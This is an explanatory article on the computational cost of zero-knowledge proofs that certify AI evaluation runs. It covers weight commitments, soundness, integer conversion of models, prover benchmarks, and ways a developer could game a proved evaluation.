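# The computational cost of zero-knowledge proofs of frontier AI evaluation runs

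## What a zero-knowledge proof of an evaluation run is

A zero-knowledge proof is a piece of data that shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret information behind it. An evaluation run is a fixed set of prompts or tasks given to one AI model, together with the model's answers and their scores. A zero-knowledge proof of an evaluation run lets a developer show outsiders that a specific model produced the answers, without revealing the model. Making the proof takes many times as much computation as running the model, and whether the method is usable for the largest models depends on that multiple.

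Suppose an agreement allows a developer to release a model only if it scored above a threshold on a safety test of 5,000 prompts. The developer runs the test and reports a pass. An inspector has to check the report but is not allowed to see the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced and that define the model, because sharing them would mean handing it over. The inspector therefore cannot rerun the test, and cannot tell from the answers alone whether they came from that model, a better-behaved one, or an employee who wrote them.

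*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed proofs for this situation and tried them on small models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions checking compliance with "AI pacing requirements" as one possible use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting co-hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, says such proofs have historically been many orders of magnitude slower than inference (running a trained model), but that the gap has been closing over the last two years.

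### The proof and its parts

The developer is the prover, which holds the weights and makes the proof. The inspector is the verifier, which checks the proof without access to the weights.

Before the test, the developer publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value computed from all of them that ties the developer to one particular set. Developers usually compute it with a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a fingerprint of perhaps 32 bytes. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and there is no practical way to find a second set of weights with the same fingerprint. To keep a secret model's weights hidden, the developer also mixes in random numbers, which stop outsiders from testing guesses against the commitment.

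The next claims are about the replies. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a prover for models with public weights, expresses the claim about one reply as y = F(W, x, r), where x is the prompt, y is the reply, W is the committed weights, F is the model's exact arithmetic, and r is a random seed that determines which word the model picks when several would fit. The inspector sees everything in the formula except W. If all 5,000 claims hold for the same commitment, the inspector can score the replies and count the passes without trusting the developer about where the replies came from.

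The witness is all the secret data the prover has to account for, including the weights and the intermediate numbers computed between prompt and reply. For one text of 16,384 tokens (word fragments) on a 32-billion-parameter model, Solberg counts about 6 × 10¹¹ numbers, or 2.4 terabytes at four bytes each. The verifier never receives the whole witness. Instead, the prover encodes it so that one false number changes the encoding almost everywhere, commits to the encoding, and then answers questions about random places in it. Because the verifier checks only those places, checking can take much less computation than repeating the run.

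The soundness error is the chance that a false claim passes the verifier's random questions. For Sable it is 2⁻¹⁰³, about one in 10³¹. It has to be very small because in practice the prover derives the questions by hashing its own messages, instead of receiving them from a live verifier. A dishonest developer can therefore retry in private until it gets questions that its false claim passes. Solberg bounds the developer's overall chance of success by the number of hash computations times the soundness error. A developer that made 2⁶⁰ attempts would succeed with a probability of at most 2⁻⁴³, about one in nine trillion.

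A proof can be sound without being zero-knowledge. Formally, a proof is zero-knowledge if there is a simulator, meaning a procedure that has the public claim but not the weights and produces fake proofs that no efficient test can tell from real ones. A real proof then carries no usable information about the weights, because anyone could have made something just like it without them.

Sable lacks this property, so its proofs would gradually leak a secret model's weights. Each proof reveals the encoded weights at 153 random places out of about 4.2 million. With one proof per prompt, Solberg's formula implies that an inspector would hold about 17% of the encoding after the 5,000-prompt run. Half of the encoding is enough to calculate every weight, and the inspector would have that much after about 19,000 proofs, or within four evaluation runs.

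The zero-knowledge property applies only to the proof, and the inspector still reads the model's replies in full. The proof may also reveal the model's general design. The system that South and colleagues built implicitly leaks whether the model is, for instance, a transformer (the design behind today's language models).

A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is also short and quick to check, and that needs no back-and-forth between the developer and the inspector. The developer makes a file that the inspector, or anyone else with the commitment, can check years later. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving individual replies from commercial models, aims for a claim that anyone can check on an ordinary CPU. Song adds that the claim is about possessing a valid computation, not about which GPU carried it out. A developer could therefore produce the answers some other way and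 do the committed model's computation afterwards. That would gain it little, because the answers must still be the ones the committed model gives, and Song points out that redoing the computation takes at least as much work as honest inference.

### What the model computes

The cost of a proof follows the model's arithmetic fairly closely, so the outline of that arithmetic is worth having.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, on which Solberg tested Sable, has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. It turns each token into a list of 5,120 numbers and passes the list through 64 layers in turn. Each layer has an attention step, which lets a token's list draw on the lists of earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model gives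 every token in the vocabulary a score, and a sampling rule uses the scores to pick the next token.

Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which multiplies the list by a large grid of weights and adds up the results. Each MLP in Qwen2.5-32B has three grids of 5,120 by 27,648, which over 64 layers account for about 27 billion of the model's 32.5 billion weights. The model also performs non-linear steps between matrix products, such as rescaling a list to a standard size, taking exponentials inside attention, or applying a fixed non-linear function to each value. These steps are a minor part of ordinary inference, but they are harder to handle in a proof because proof systems natively support additions and multiplications of whole numbers, not exponentials or rounding.

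A model runs in two modes. In prefill, it processes all positions of a known text in parallel, in one pass. In generation, it produces one token, appends it to the text, and repeats, so four output tokens take four sequential steps (vLLM, 2026). Generation uses a GPU inefficiently when it serves a single request. On Solberg's engine, prefill takes about 0.3 milliseconds per token and generation takes 37.

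Proving resembles prefill because the reply already exists when the developer starts the proof. The prover can therefore process the prompt and reply in one pass and check that the sampling rule produces each token of the reply. Solberg shows that for an exact, deterministic model this is equivalent to proving the generation step by step. A 500-token prompt with a 500-token reply needs one pass over 999 positions, because the last token of the reply is not an input to the model.

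Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, so only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters are active for a given token. FlashProve, the prover that Anthropic released in November 2026, exploits the same gap on a larger scale, with 400 billion total parameters and roughly 17 billion active ones (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The commitment has to cover every weight, but the proof of a reply can skip the experts that the router did not choose. Using fewer experts does not reduce the work of proving attention, so proving a model with a tenth of the active parameters takes more than a tenth of the work.

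### Five costs

Five quantities describe what a proof system requires. For scale, a transcript is a prompt plus every token of the reply, and if transcripts in the 5,000-prompt run average 1,000 tokens, the run totals 5 million tokens.

- Prover time per token falls on the developer and grows with the whole run. Every 10 milliseconds per token adds about 14 hours on one GPU.
- Prover memory does not grow with the number of prompts, since the prover can take them a batch at a time. It decides which machines can do the job and how long a transcript can be. Solberg's prover handled 16,384 tokens on a GPU with 96 GB of memory and ran out of room on a text of about 32,000. Memory also trades against time: Sable recomputes parts of the witness because it has nowhere to store them.
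- One-time commitment time is what the developer spends on fingerprinting the weights. One commitment can serve the whole run, but any further training changes the weights and calls for a new one.
- Proof size matters for storage and transfer. Each megabyte per prompt makes 5 gigabytes for the run.
- Verifier time falls on the inspector. Each second per prompt makes 83 minutes on one machine, and the work divides easily among several.

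Prover time "per token" can mean time per token certified or time per token processed, and the two differ widely when a proof runs through a long text to certify a single token of it. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a kind of check that takes less computation, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one next token after a 1,024-token prompt. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives 17 tokens per second for a single request. This is the same speed counted in tokens processed, since 1,024 tokens in 58.8 seconds is 17.4 tokens per second. Batching 24 requests together raises the speed to 111 tokens per second. Unless stated otherwise, prover time per token below means time per token processed.

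### Proving overhead and its baselines

Proving overhead is the prover's compute divided by the compute of running the model on the same text. Headlines quote this figure, but it depends heavily on which measurement of inference is the denominator. Solberg's published timings show how much. Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove one text of 4,096 tokens, of which the model generated the last 16. The table divides this time by four measurements of inference time on the same GPU. Two come from Solberg's engine, which runs the whole-number version of the model that the proof covers, and two from SGLang, a serving program that ran the model in 8-bit floating point.

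| What the proof is compared with | Inference time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Solberg's engine, prefill and generation | 1.86 s | 50 |
| Solberg's engine, up to the first generated token | 1.30 s | 71 |
| SGLang, prefill and generation | about 1.06 s | about 90 |
| SGLang, prefill alone | 0.46 s | about 200 |

The proof is the same in every row, but the overhead looks lower when the engine is slow or the denominator includes generation. Including generation has a stronger effect for the mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, because Solberg's engine generates slowly with it. The overhead for that model is 17 with generation included and 41 against prefill alone. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so all these ratios exclude any overhead from hiding the weights.

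With long replies, proving can take less time per token than generating the replies one at a time. The proof for Qwen2.5-32B takes 22.6 milliseconds per token, while generating one reply at a time on the same engine takes 37.4. A server that generates many replies together takes far less time for each. For the similar model Qwen3-32B, Solberg measured 26.6 tokens per second with one request and 412 with 32. An evaluation run has 5,000 prompts ready from the start, so a developer would certainly batch them, and the batched rate is the fair one to compare with the proof.

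Server load affects the overhead for the same reason. A busier server handles more tokens per GPU-second, so the overhead rises even though the prover is no slower. Pogorelec reports an overhead for FlashProve of about 72 across runs and about 94 at the heaviest load tested. Song gives nearly the same range, 71 to 93, and describes the baseline as prefill.

The ratio of 72 compares GPU time. The inference server in that comparison used eight H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre GPUs, and the prover used one, so in elapsed time the prover would take about 576 times as long as the server for the same tokens. Comparisons are even less exact when the prover runs on CPU cores and the model runs on a GPU, because the ratio then combines the extra computation needed for proving with the difference between the chips.

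GPU-seconds per token on a named GPU are therefore a safer basis for the developer's budget than any overhead ratio. The ratio is still useful for showing how much computing the proof adds to a run the developer has to pay for anyway, provided that the proof and the run are both measured on the hardware and at the batch sizes the developer would use.

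## Deciding what the proof must show

The developer and the inspector have to agree on the exact statement to be proved before anyone can estimate the cost. For a whole evaluation run, the public part of the statement consists of the weight commitment C, the prompts x₁ to x_N, a decoding policy P, a random number n from the inspector, the replies y₁ to y_N, a scoring function S and a total T. The developer claims to know weights W for which three things hold:

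1. C is a commitment to W.
2. Each reply yᵢ equals F(W, xᵢ, rᵢ), where F follows policy P and the seed rᵢ is a hash of n, C, P, xᵢ and i.
3. T = S(x₁, y₁) + S(x₂, y₂) + … + S(x_N, y_N).

In the 5,000-prompt example, S gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The first two lines extend Solberg's statement from one reply to many, and the third adds the score. Nearly all the computation is in the second line.

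The proof must show that the developer knows W, not just that a suitable W exists. There are far more possible sets of weights than 32-byte fingerprints, so a set that fits both the fingerprint and the replies very probably exists even if nobody has it. Song therefore requires knowledge soundness, which means that only a party holding the secret values can make a proof that passes.

In line 2, each xᵢ must be the complete token sequence that the model read, including any system prompt (instructions placed before the user's text). Otherwise the developer could add a hidden instruction to refuse dangerous requests and then prove, correctly, that the model refused them. The policy also needs a stopping rule. Without one, any shortened version of a valid reply would also be valid, so a developer could cut a reply off just before its dangerous part. Under Solberg's rule, a reply ends at its first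 stop token or at an agreed maximum length. FlashProve does not enforce such a rule, but an inspector who sees the replies can check the last token.

Someone other than the developer should set the constants in F, such as the tables that replace exponentials, because whoever chooses the tables can change what the model computes.

### The first demonstration, in 2024

South and colleagues gave the first end-to-end demonstration of a proved evaluation. They used ezkl, a toolkit that converts a model from the standard ONNX file format into constraints, the equations that a zkSNARK can prove. For each test example they made one proof that a model with a given weight fingerprint turns this input into this output. They then described three ways to package the proofs into a claim about a score:

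- A plain bundle contains all the proofs and outputs, and the inspector computes the score. Later readers can compute other measures from it, such as whether a face-recognition model is less accurate for some groups of people. A competitor can also use the outputs to train a copycat model.
- An aggregation circuit proves that all the individual proofs are valid. It produces a single proof but still reveals the outputs.
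- A score-only circuit does the same and also calculates the score, so the developer can publish the accuracy and keep the outputs secret.

South and colleagues tested eight small models on data that included MNIST (images of handwritten digits), CelebA (photographs of faces) and a sample of HumanEval (programming problems). The table shows the resources needed for one proof for five of the models. They found that the size of the proving key, a file the prover has to hold in memory, was the main limit on how large a model they could handle.

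| Model | Parameters | Proving time | Proving key | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 14 MB | 0.02 s |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 390 MB | 0.03 s |
| LSTM (an older kind of language model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB | 0.10 s |
| Face-image decoder | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 16 GB | 0.42 s |
| nanoGPT (a small transformer) | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 219 GB | 2.69 s |

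The parameter count was a poor guide to proving time. nanoGPT has a quarter of the face decoder's parameters but performs four times as many operations, and its proof took 20 times as long. South and colleagues describe proving time as roughly linear in the number of constraints, but it grew much faster between these two models, since nanoGPT has only 4.7 times as many constraints.

Earlier provers needed a separate proof for every generated token. At 2,781 seconds per proof, proving a 100-token program written by nanoGPT would have taken 77 hours on one machine, and proving a 5,000-question test with one-token answers would have taken 161 days. Several machines could have shared the work, but larger models need more computation per proof, and the model in FlashProve's tests has 1.6 million times as many parameters as nanoGPT. Newer provers cover the whole transcript in one pass.

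### One proof per prompt or one for the score

A plain bundle still requires the least computation, because it adds nothing to the prover's work. Solberg's figures allow a rough estimate of what aggregation would add. Checking Sable's proof for a 4,096-token text takes about 4.2 million steps of a hash function, and proving each step takes at least 2.8 microseconds. Aggregation would therefore add at least 12 seconds per text to a proof that takes 92.5 seconds, an increase of about 13%.

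The developer can also prove several transcripts together from the start. Sable proves four 4,096-token texts together in 253 seconds, compared with 370 seconds for four separate proofs. The prompts in a batch must all be the same length, as must the replies, and the verifier must be allowed to see all of them. An inspector with access to the whole run can see everything, but real test prompts vary in length, so the developer would have to group them by length or pad them.

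Some scores can be computed without generating replies. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs about training, defines a single statement for a whole test, which is that the committed weights attain a value v of the training objective on a public set of texts. A language model's usual training objective measures how well it predicts existing text, so this statement needs no decoding policy, seed or separate grader. It would suit a measure of general language ability, but a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests needs the actual replies.

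### Public or hidden test items

If the prompts are public, the inspector reads them and the proof takes them as given. To hide them from the public, the developer replaces them in the statement with a commitment, and the proof has to show that the model's inputs match it. The 5 million tokens of the example run take up about 20 MB at four bytes each, so at Solberg's speed of 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte block, the hashing adds only about a second to the whole run.

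Hiding the questions adds more computation indirectly than directly. Replies often reveal the questions, so the developer has to hide the replies too, and then the grading has to happen inside the proof. South and colleagues also point out that outsiders can learn nothing from a score on an unknown test alone. They suggest that a regulator could keep a test off the internet so that developers cannot train on it, or that a developer could run successive models on the same committed test to show improvement. The developer still sees the regulator's prompts, because it has to run the model on them, so the test is fresh only once for each developer, and only if the developer commits to its weights before receiving the prompts.

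### Greedy decoding or sampling

Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs the token with the highest score, so each prompt has exactly one correct reply and the seed doesn't matter. The prover has to show that no token in the vocabulary scored higher than the chosen one. This is a simple statement to prove, but deployed chatbots usually sample, and a greedy test can miss a harmful reply that a user would get one time in fifty.

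Sable can also prove sampled replies. Its sampling rule gives each token a whole-number weight of up to 4,096 based on its probability and lays the weights end to end along a line. A pseudo-random number computed from the seed and the token's position determines a point on that line, and the model outputs the token whose stretch contains it.

To prove this, Sable has to calculate an exponential for each of the 152,064 vocabulary entries at every generated token. Provers usually handle exponentials by looking them up in a table. Solberg counts about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens, or 43 million per token, so one more lookup per vocabulary entry adds less than 1%. Because of rounding, the rule never picks a token that is less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the top one, which could affect tests for very rare behaviour.

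The number of tokens each proof certifies affects the compute required far more. By default, FlashProve certifies only one greedy token per 1,024-token window, so a 500-token reply would take 500 windows, or about 77 minutes of GPU time at the batched speed of 111 tokens per second. An optional policy covers every token of a stored reply, which would take about 9 seconds at the same speed if the prompt and reply fit in one window. However, Solberg notes that this policy holds each token to a looser criterion than greedy choice, so the inspector would need to know how far a developer could alter a reply and still pass.

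Descriptions of FlashProve differ on sampling. Solberg writes that it does not check sampling, while Song lists "greedy or fixed-seed decoding" among its features.

### Grading

If the inspector can read the replies, grading can often stay outside the proof. The inspector can compare answers with a key, use a sandbox to run code the model wrote, or run a grader model with public weights. Grading has to go into the proof if the replies are secret or the grader is a secret model.

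Exact-match grading inside a proof takes very little computation because it only compares a few tokens, but grading code is much harder. According to South and colleagues, a developer who wanted to keep HumanEval answers secret would have to prove that the model generated the tokens in the right order, that the resulting program ran correctly, and what it output. One tool for this is a zkVM, a proof system that can show that an ordinary program ran correctly. In *microLean and macroLean*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an existing checker for mathematical proofs inside a zkVM and found the approach viable, though limited by current tools. A developer could grade a test of mathematical proof-writing in the same way.

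A secret grader model needs its own commitment, as well as a fixed prompt and decoding policy. Proving the grader's output can easily take more compute than proving the output of the model under test. Suppose the grader is the same size, reads 300 tokens of instructions and the 1,000-token transcript, and writes a 100-token verdict. The developer must then prove 1,400 extra tokens per prompt, so proving the whole run takes 2.4 times as much compute as it would without the grader. A smaller grader or a one-word verdict would reduce this.

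### Tool calls in agent tasks

In an agent task, the model calls tools such as a web browser or a command line, and their output becomes part of the text it reads. The statement has to mark which tokens the model wrote and which came from outside. The decoding rule applies only to the model's own tokens, but the prover has to run the model over every token. If the agent opens a 20,000-token log file, proving the model's processing of that file takes almost as much computation as proving a 20,000-token reply.

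Proving one pass over the finished transcript takes much less computation than making a fresh proof for every turn. Ten turns that add 1,000 tokens each come to 10,000 tokens in one pass, but to 55,000 if each proof starts from the beginning. A single pass works only if each turn adds to the text without changing what came before. Many agent programs delete or summarise old messages to save space, and the prover then has to process the edited text again. For separate proofs, Song links the turns in a chain, where each turn's commitment includes the one before it. The inspector has to keep the latest link to detect whether the developer has replayed an earlier turn.

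None of this shows that the tool results were real, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of outside tool outputs from the guarantee. A developer could insert a fake error message just as the model was about to complete a dangerous task, and the proof would still be valid. The inspector could prevent this by running the tools on its own machines and signing each result, which adds hardly any computation. Proving the tools' execution in a zkVM would remove the need to trust whoever runs them, but the proof would then have to cover every program the agent used.

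### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof does not show whether the developer made other runs that it did not report. Suppose a model passes its test with 10% of possible seeds. A developer that could try 20 seeds would have an 88% chance of at least one pass, and could then give a valid proof of that run. To prevent this, the seed depends on the inspector's number n, and the inspector should issue only one n per commitment, after the developer has committed. Song's design also mixes in a random number from the provider, but does not stop the provider from retrying that number. This gap would matter more in an evaluation than in ordinary use.

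A developer that dislikes its seed can still refuse to finish and ask for another. Solberg suggests counting refusals, or sending the seed only under a commitment that obliges the developer to answer. An honest prover may also fail to produce a proof, because Sable's arithmetic is undefined when an intermediate value leaves its allowed range, and the prover then has to abort. Anyone can confirm such a failure if the weights are public, but when they are secret the inspector cannot tell it from a refusal, so the agreement should count every missing proof against the developer. On a test of dangerous abilities, that means scoring the item as if the model had succeeded.

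Developers can choose favorable models as well as favorable seeds. A developer that already has the prompts could privately test 20 versions of a model and commit to the one with the best score, and greedy decoding would not prevent this. This is another reason to require the commitment before the inspector releases the prompts. Even then, the proof cannot show whether the test measured the model's real ability.

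The committed model may also differ from the one the developer deploys. South and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, because a vendor could tune a model for safety at the expense of performance, report the tuned model's results, and then serve the untuned version. They propose letting users challenge individual replies, which the developer must then prove came from the committed model. At Sable's speed for Qwen2.5-32B, proving a 1,000-token transcript would take about 23 seconds of GPU time, not counting any extra computation to hide the weights. Each challenge covers only one reply, so the inspector would need a steady supply of random challenges. If the developer uses the model only internally, there are no outside users to send challenges, and the inspector would need access to a record of the model's actual use.

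## Converting the model to arithmetic that can be proved

Language models compute with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and a movable point. Developers usually release models in BF16, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant decimal digits, so almost every operation rounds its result. Proof systems work in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p. Results that go past p − 1 wrap round to 0, like hours on a clock. In Sable, p is 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or 2,130,706,433. Field arithmetic never rounds, and proofs depend on this because the verifier's random checks test exact equations. The developer therefore has to restate the model in whole numbers before proving anything about it. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists computation, memory and the potential loss of precision among the difficulties of proving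 language models.

### A dot product in whole numbers

A matrix product is a collection of dot products. Each one multiplies every activation in a list (activations are the numbers a model computes as it runs) by the matching weight and adds up the results. The table shows a three-term dot product converted to integers. The scales are 1/64 for activations and 1/256 for weights, the smallest powers of two that keep every scaled number between −127 and 127.

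| | Term 1 | Term 2 | Term 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.50 | −1.20 | 1.90 |
| Activation × 64, rounded | 32 | −77 | 122 |
| Weight | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| Weight × 256, rounded | 77 | 26 | −64 |
| Product of the two integers | 2,464 | −2,002 | −7,808 |

The true answer is 0.15 − 0.12 − 0.475 = −0.445. The integer products add up to −7,346, and dividing by both scale factors gives −7,346 / 16,384 ≈ −0.448. The field has no negative numbers, so the prover writes −7,346 as p − 7,346.

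The next step of the model takes 8-bit numbers, so the result must be scaled down. Dividing −7,346 by 64 gives −114.8, which rounds to −115 and represents −0.449 at a scale of 1/256. Because the field has no rounding operation, the prover supplies a quotient of −115 and a remainder of 14. The proof then shows that −7,346 = 64 × (−115) + 14 and that both numbers lie in their allowed ranges (−32 to 31 for the remainder). Without the range checks, a dishonest developer could claim a quotient of 50 and make up the difference with a remainder of −10,546.

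Different steps need different scales. *NanoZK* (2026), a layer-by-layer proof system, uses 15 fractional bits for normalised values between −1 and 1, but only 9 for a sum of squares that can reach 64.

Sums must also stay small enough not to wrap around, because a false result that differs from the true one by a multiple of p would satisfy the same equation. The longest dot products in Qwen2.5-32B's weight matrices have 27,648 terms. With 8-bit inputs, their sums cannot exceed 446 million in absolute value, which fits easily in the field. With 16-bit inputs, they could reach 30 trillion, so the prover would have to use a larger field or split each number into pieces, and either adds work.

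### An integer version of the whole model

Sable and FlashProve convert every step of the model to integer arithmetic. A lookup argument proves that each exponential or other tabulated value came from the right table. Sable's exponential table for attention has about 8.4 million entries.

Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, estimated how much computation integers save over floating point. For one token, proving the products with the seven weight matrices in one layer of Qwen2.5-14B took 95 seconds with 16-bit integers. They estimated that floating point would take about 33.9 hours, extrapolating from eight columns of each matrix. Over all 48 layers, that is 76 minutes for integers and 67 days for floating point. Floating point takes longer because the proof has to handle exponents, normalisation and rounding at every operation, while an integer proof rounds only once per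 dot product.

Using fewer bits saves little additional proving time. Yoon and colleagues proved GPT-2 Small with weights or activations of 8 to 16 bits, and every combination took 103 to 109 seconds. Extra precision therefore adds little proving time until the numbers become too large for the field, which happens at a lower precision in Sable's small field. Solberg estimates that using 12 bits instead of 8 for queries and keys, the numbers that attention compares, would multiply proving time by 1.3 at 4,096 tokens and by 1.7 at 16,384.

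The choice of scale matters as much as the number of bits. When Yoon and colleagues fixed one scale in advance for each set of activations, 8-bit activations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, more than tenfold in most of their nine models. Reducing the weights to 8 bits raised it by at most about a fifth. At 12 bits, choosing a new scale for each token removed nearly all of this increase. On web text, it lowered the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B from 17.30 to 9.13, compared with 9.12 for the original model. Yoon and colleagues warn that computing scales from the input can greatly increase the computation needed for a proof. Sable still computes them this way, with a power-of-two scale for each token's list of numbers, which helps make 8-bit activations workable.

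A table whose entries are too far apart can ruin a model. Yoon and colleagues describe a normalisation step in Qwen2.5-7B whose inputs ranged from 0 to about 65,461. A table with 65,536 entries had a spacing of nearly 1, so 66% of the inputs were mapped to the entry for zero. With tables of that size throughout, the model's perplexity rose about 1,500-fold. Enlarging only the tables for the main normalisation steps, to 16.8 million entries each, brought perplexity back to within 0.2% of its original value.

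### Integer products with floating-point non-linear steps

Attestable, a start-up, says it proves all non-linear operations in floating point but converts matrix products to 8-bit integers, as quoted in *Cryptographic proofs over inference* (2026), noze's review of the published figures. Attestable calls the conversion a temporary limitation.

The hybrid uses computationally intensive floating-point proofs only for the non-linear steps, which are far fewer than the multiplications. It is unclear how much these proofs add to the total computing requirements because, according to noze, the company's post gives neither the total proving time nor the prover's memory.

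It should avoid failures like that of the normalisation table in Qwen2.5-7B, but it would be little more accurate than well-made tables. When Solberg replaced Sable's softmax, the exponential step in attention, with a floating-point version, perplexity did not improve. Using 12-bit queries and keys removed 37% of the gap to the BF16 model. Attestable's accuracy therefore probably depends mostly on how it rounds the inputs to its matrix products, including those inside attention.

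### Proofs of native floating-point operations

A proof of the GPU's own arithmetic would need no substitute model. Song's FlashProve-Next aims to prove ordinary BF16 and 8-bit serving by setting a rounding rule for each operation. In Song's calibration on five models, the rules rejected none of about 3.8 million honest blocks and rows, which shows that an honest developer would pass. The inspector also needs to know how far a dishonest developer could alter the results within the rules, and whether small permitted changes could accumulate enough to change an output token.

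In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose native proofs for training. The developer would rerun the disputed step on a GPU and supply the intermediate values. A zkVM with special-purpose components for BF16 and 32-bit arithmetic would then check randomly chosen entries. They have not yet measured the method's performance and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years. They consider the difference between integer and GPU arithmetic acceptable for inference but not for training, where the aim is to show which operations the hardware performed. Whether the difference is acceptable for an evaluation depends on how much it changes the score.

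### How much the answers change

A Sable proof covers only the integer model, not the BF16 model from which the developer derived it. If a developer ran its test on the BF16 model and then proved a run of the integer model, the replies would often differ.

Solberg compared the two versions of each of three models. In the table, agreement is the share of positions in Wikipedia text at which both versions rank the same next token first. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

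| Model | Perplexity increase | Agreement | MMLU, BF16 to integer | GSM8K, BF16 to integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.3% | 86.3% | 83.2% to 81.8% | 88.6% to 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.6% | 82.4% | 81.8% to 80.4% | 93.9% to 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.9% | 88.7% | 79.6% to 78.0% | 92.7% to 91.4% |

Ordinary 8-bit versions, which companies already use to serve models cheaply, stayed closer to BF16, agreeing with it 92% to 96% of the time. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model disagrees with the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another, and that its developers ran no task benchmarks.

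Using more bits brings the converted model's predictions closer to the original's. Yoon and colleagues compared the two models' top five candidates for the next token on Wikipedia text. The overlap was 94% to 96% with 16-bit weights and activations and the larger normalisation tables where needed, and 65% to 88% at 12 bits. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant loss of accuracy for GPT-2 and Gemma 3.

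Agreement figures understate how often whole replies differ, because they apply only when both versions are given the same preceding text. Once one token differs, the versions continue from different texts. Even with 99% agreement per token and independent disagreements, fewer than 1% of 500-token replies would be identical. Most differences are harmless changes of wording, which is why the benchmark scores fall by only one or two points.

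Conversion can also change a model's answers more systematically. Under Solberg's maths prompt, the BF16 version of Qwen3-32B opened 92 of its 1,319 answers in a chatty, step-by-step style, while the integer version opened 527 that way. Answers in that style were right less often. Conversion could plausibly cause a similar shift in how a model phrases or hedges a refusal, which neither perplexity nor a maths score would reveal.

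### Scores near the threshold

The 1.7-point fall in Qwen3-32B's GSM8K score is the net effect of 54 problems that only the BF16 version solved and 31 that only the integer version solved. At the same rates, about 205 passes would become failures on a 5,000-prompt test and about 118 failures would become passes, a net loss of 87. A model that cleared the threshold by 50 prompts in BF16 would probably fail after conversion.

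Even if 322 changed results were each equally likely to raise or lower the score, together they would typically move it by about 18 prompts, or 0.4 percentage points. A score closer to the threshold than that could cross it because of the conversion alone.

On a test of dangerous abilities, a low score counts as a pass, so a conversion that makes the model slightly worse helps the developer. The developer also has some choice about how to convert the model. For the two Qwen3 models, Solberg changed only how queries and keys shared the available precision, and MMLU scores rose by 2.6 and 3.0 points with no extra computation for proving. A developer that wanted a low score could leave out such improvements. The agreement should therefore fix in advance both the whole conversion procedure, not only the tables, and a minimum accuracy on ordinary tasks.

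### Why GPU inference is not repeatable

Matching a proof to an earlier floating-point run is also difficult because the run may not be repeatable. Floating-point sums depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums into parts, and the software chooses the split partly based on how many requests it processes together (the batch size). The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores on a busy server than on a quiet one, and occasionally a different token.

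*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that little of this variation is truly random. Repeated runs gave identical bits when the type of GPU, software, number format, batch size and division of the model between GPUs were the same. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference. The exceptions came from certain routines for 4- and 8-bit weights, which add parts of a sum in whatever order they finish.

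One remedy is to use kernels (GPU programs) that add in the same order whatever the batch size. According to Cankaya, a 2025 version from Thinking Machines Lab reduced throughput by about 20%, whereas DeepSeek claims in its 2026 report on its V4 models that the overhead is minimal overall and negligible for generation. For training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% on a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly from the backward pass, which inference does not need.

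Cankaya's alternative keeps the kernels unchanged and records the batch size at every step, along with the hardware and software configuration. A program running on ordinary CPUs then reproduced, bit for bit, the intermediate results that four types of Nvidia GPU had computed for Qwen3-4B's layers. This repeatability gives a native floating-point proof exact values to prove, but the proof would still have to account for every rounding step. Cankaya needed a 4-gigabyte table for just one exponential instruction.

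### Running the evaluation on the integer model

The practical solution is to convert the model to integer arithmetic first and run the evaluation on the converted version. Integer sums are the same in any order, so batch size no longer affects the replies, and the inspector scores exactly the replies that the developer proves.

This requires serving software that computes the integer model exactly, as Solberg's engine does. With 32 concurrent requests on Qwen2.5-32B, the engine generated 429 tokens per second, 79% of the rate of an 8-bit floating-point version in SGLang, and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. At those rates, 5,000 prompts of 500 tokens with 500-token replies would take about 1.8 hours on one GPU, compared with 1.4 hours for the floating-point version. The proof would take about 31 hours at Sable's speed, so the slower run adds little to the total. The engine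 generated only 131 tokens per second for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, so models of this type need more engineering.

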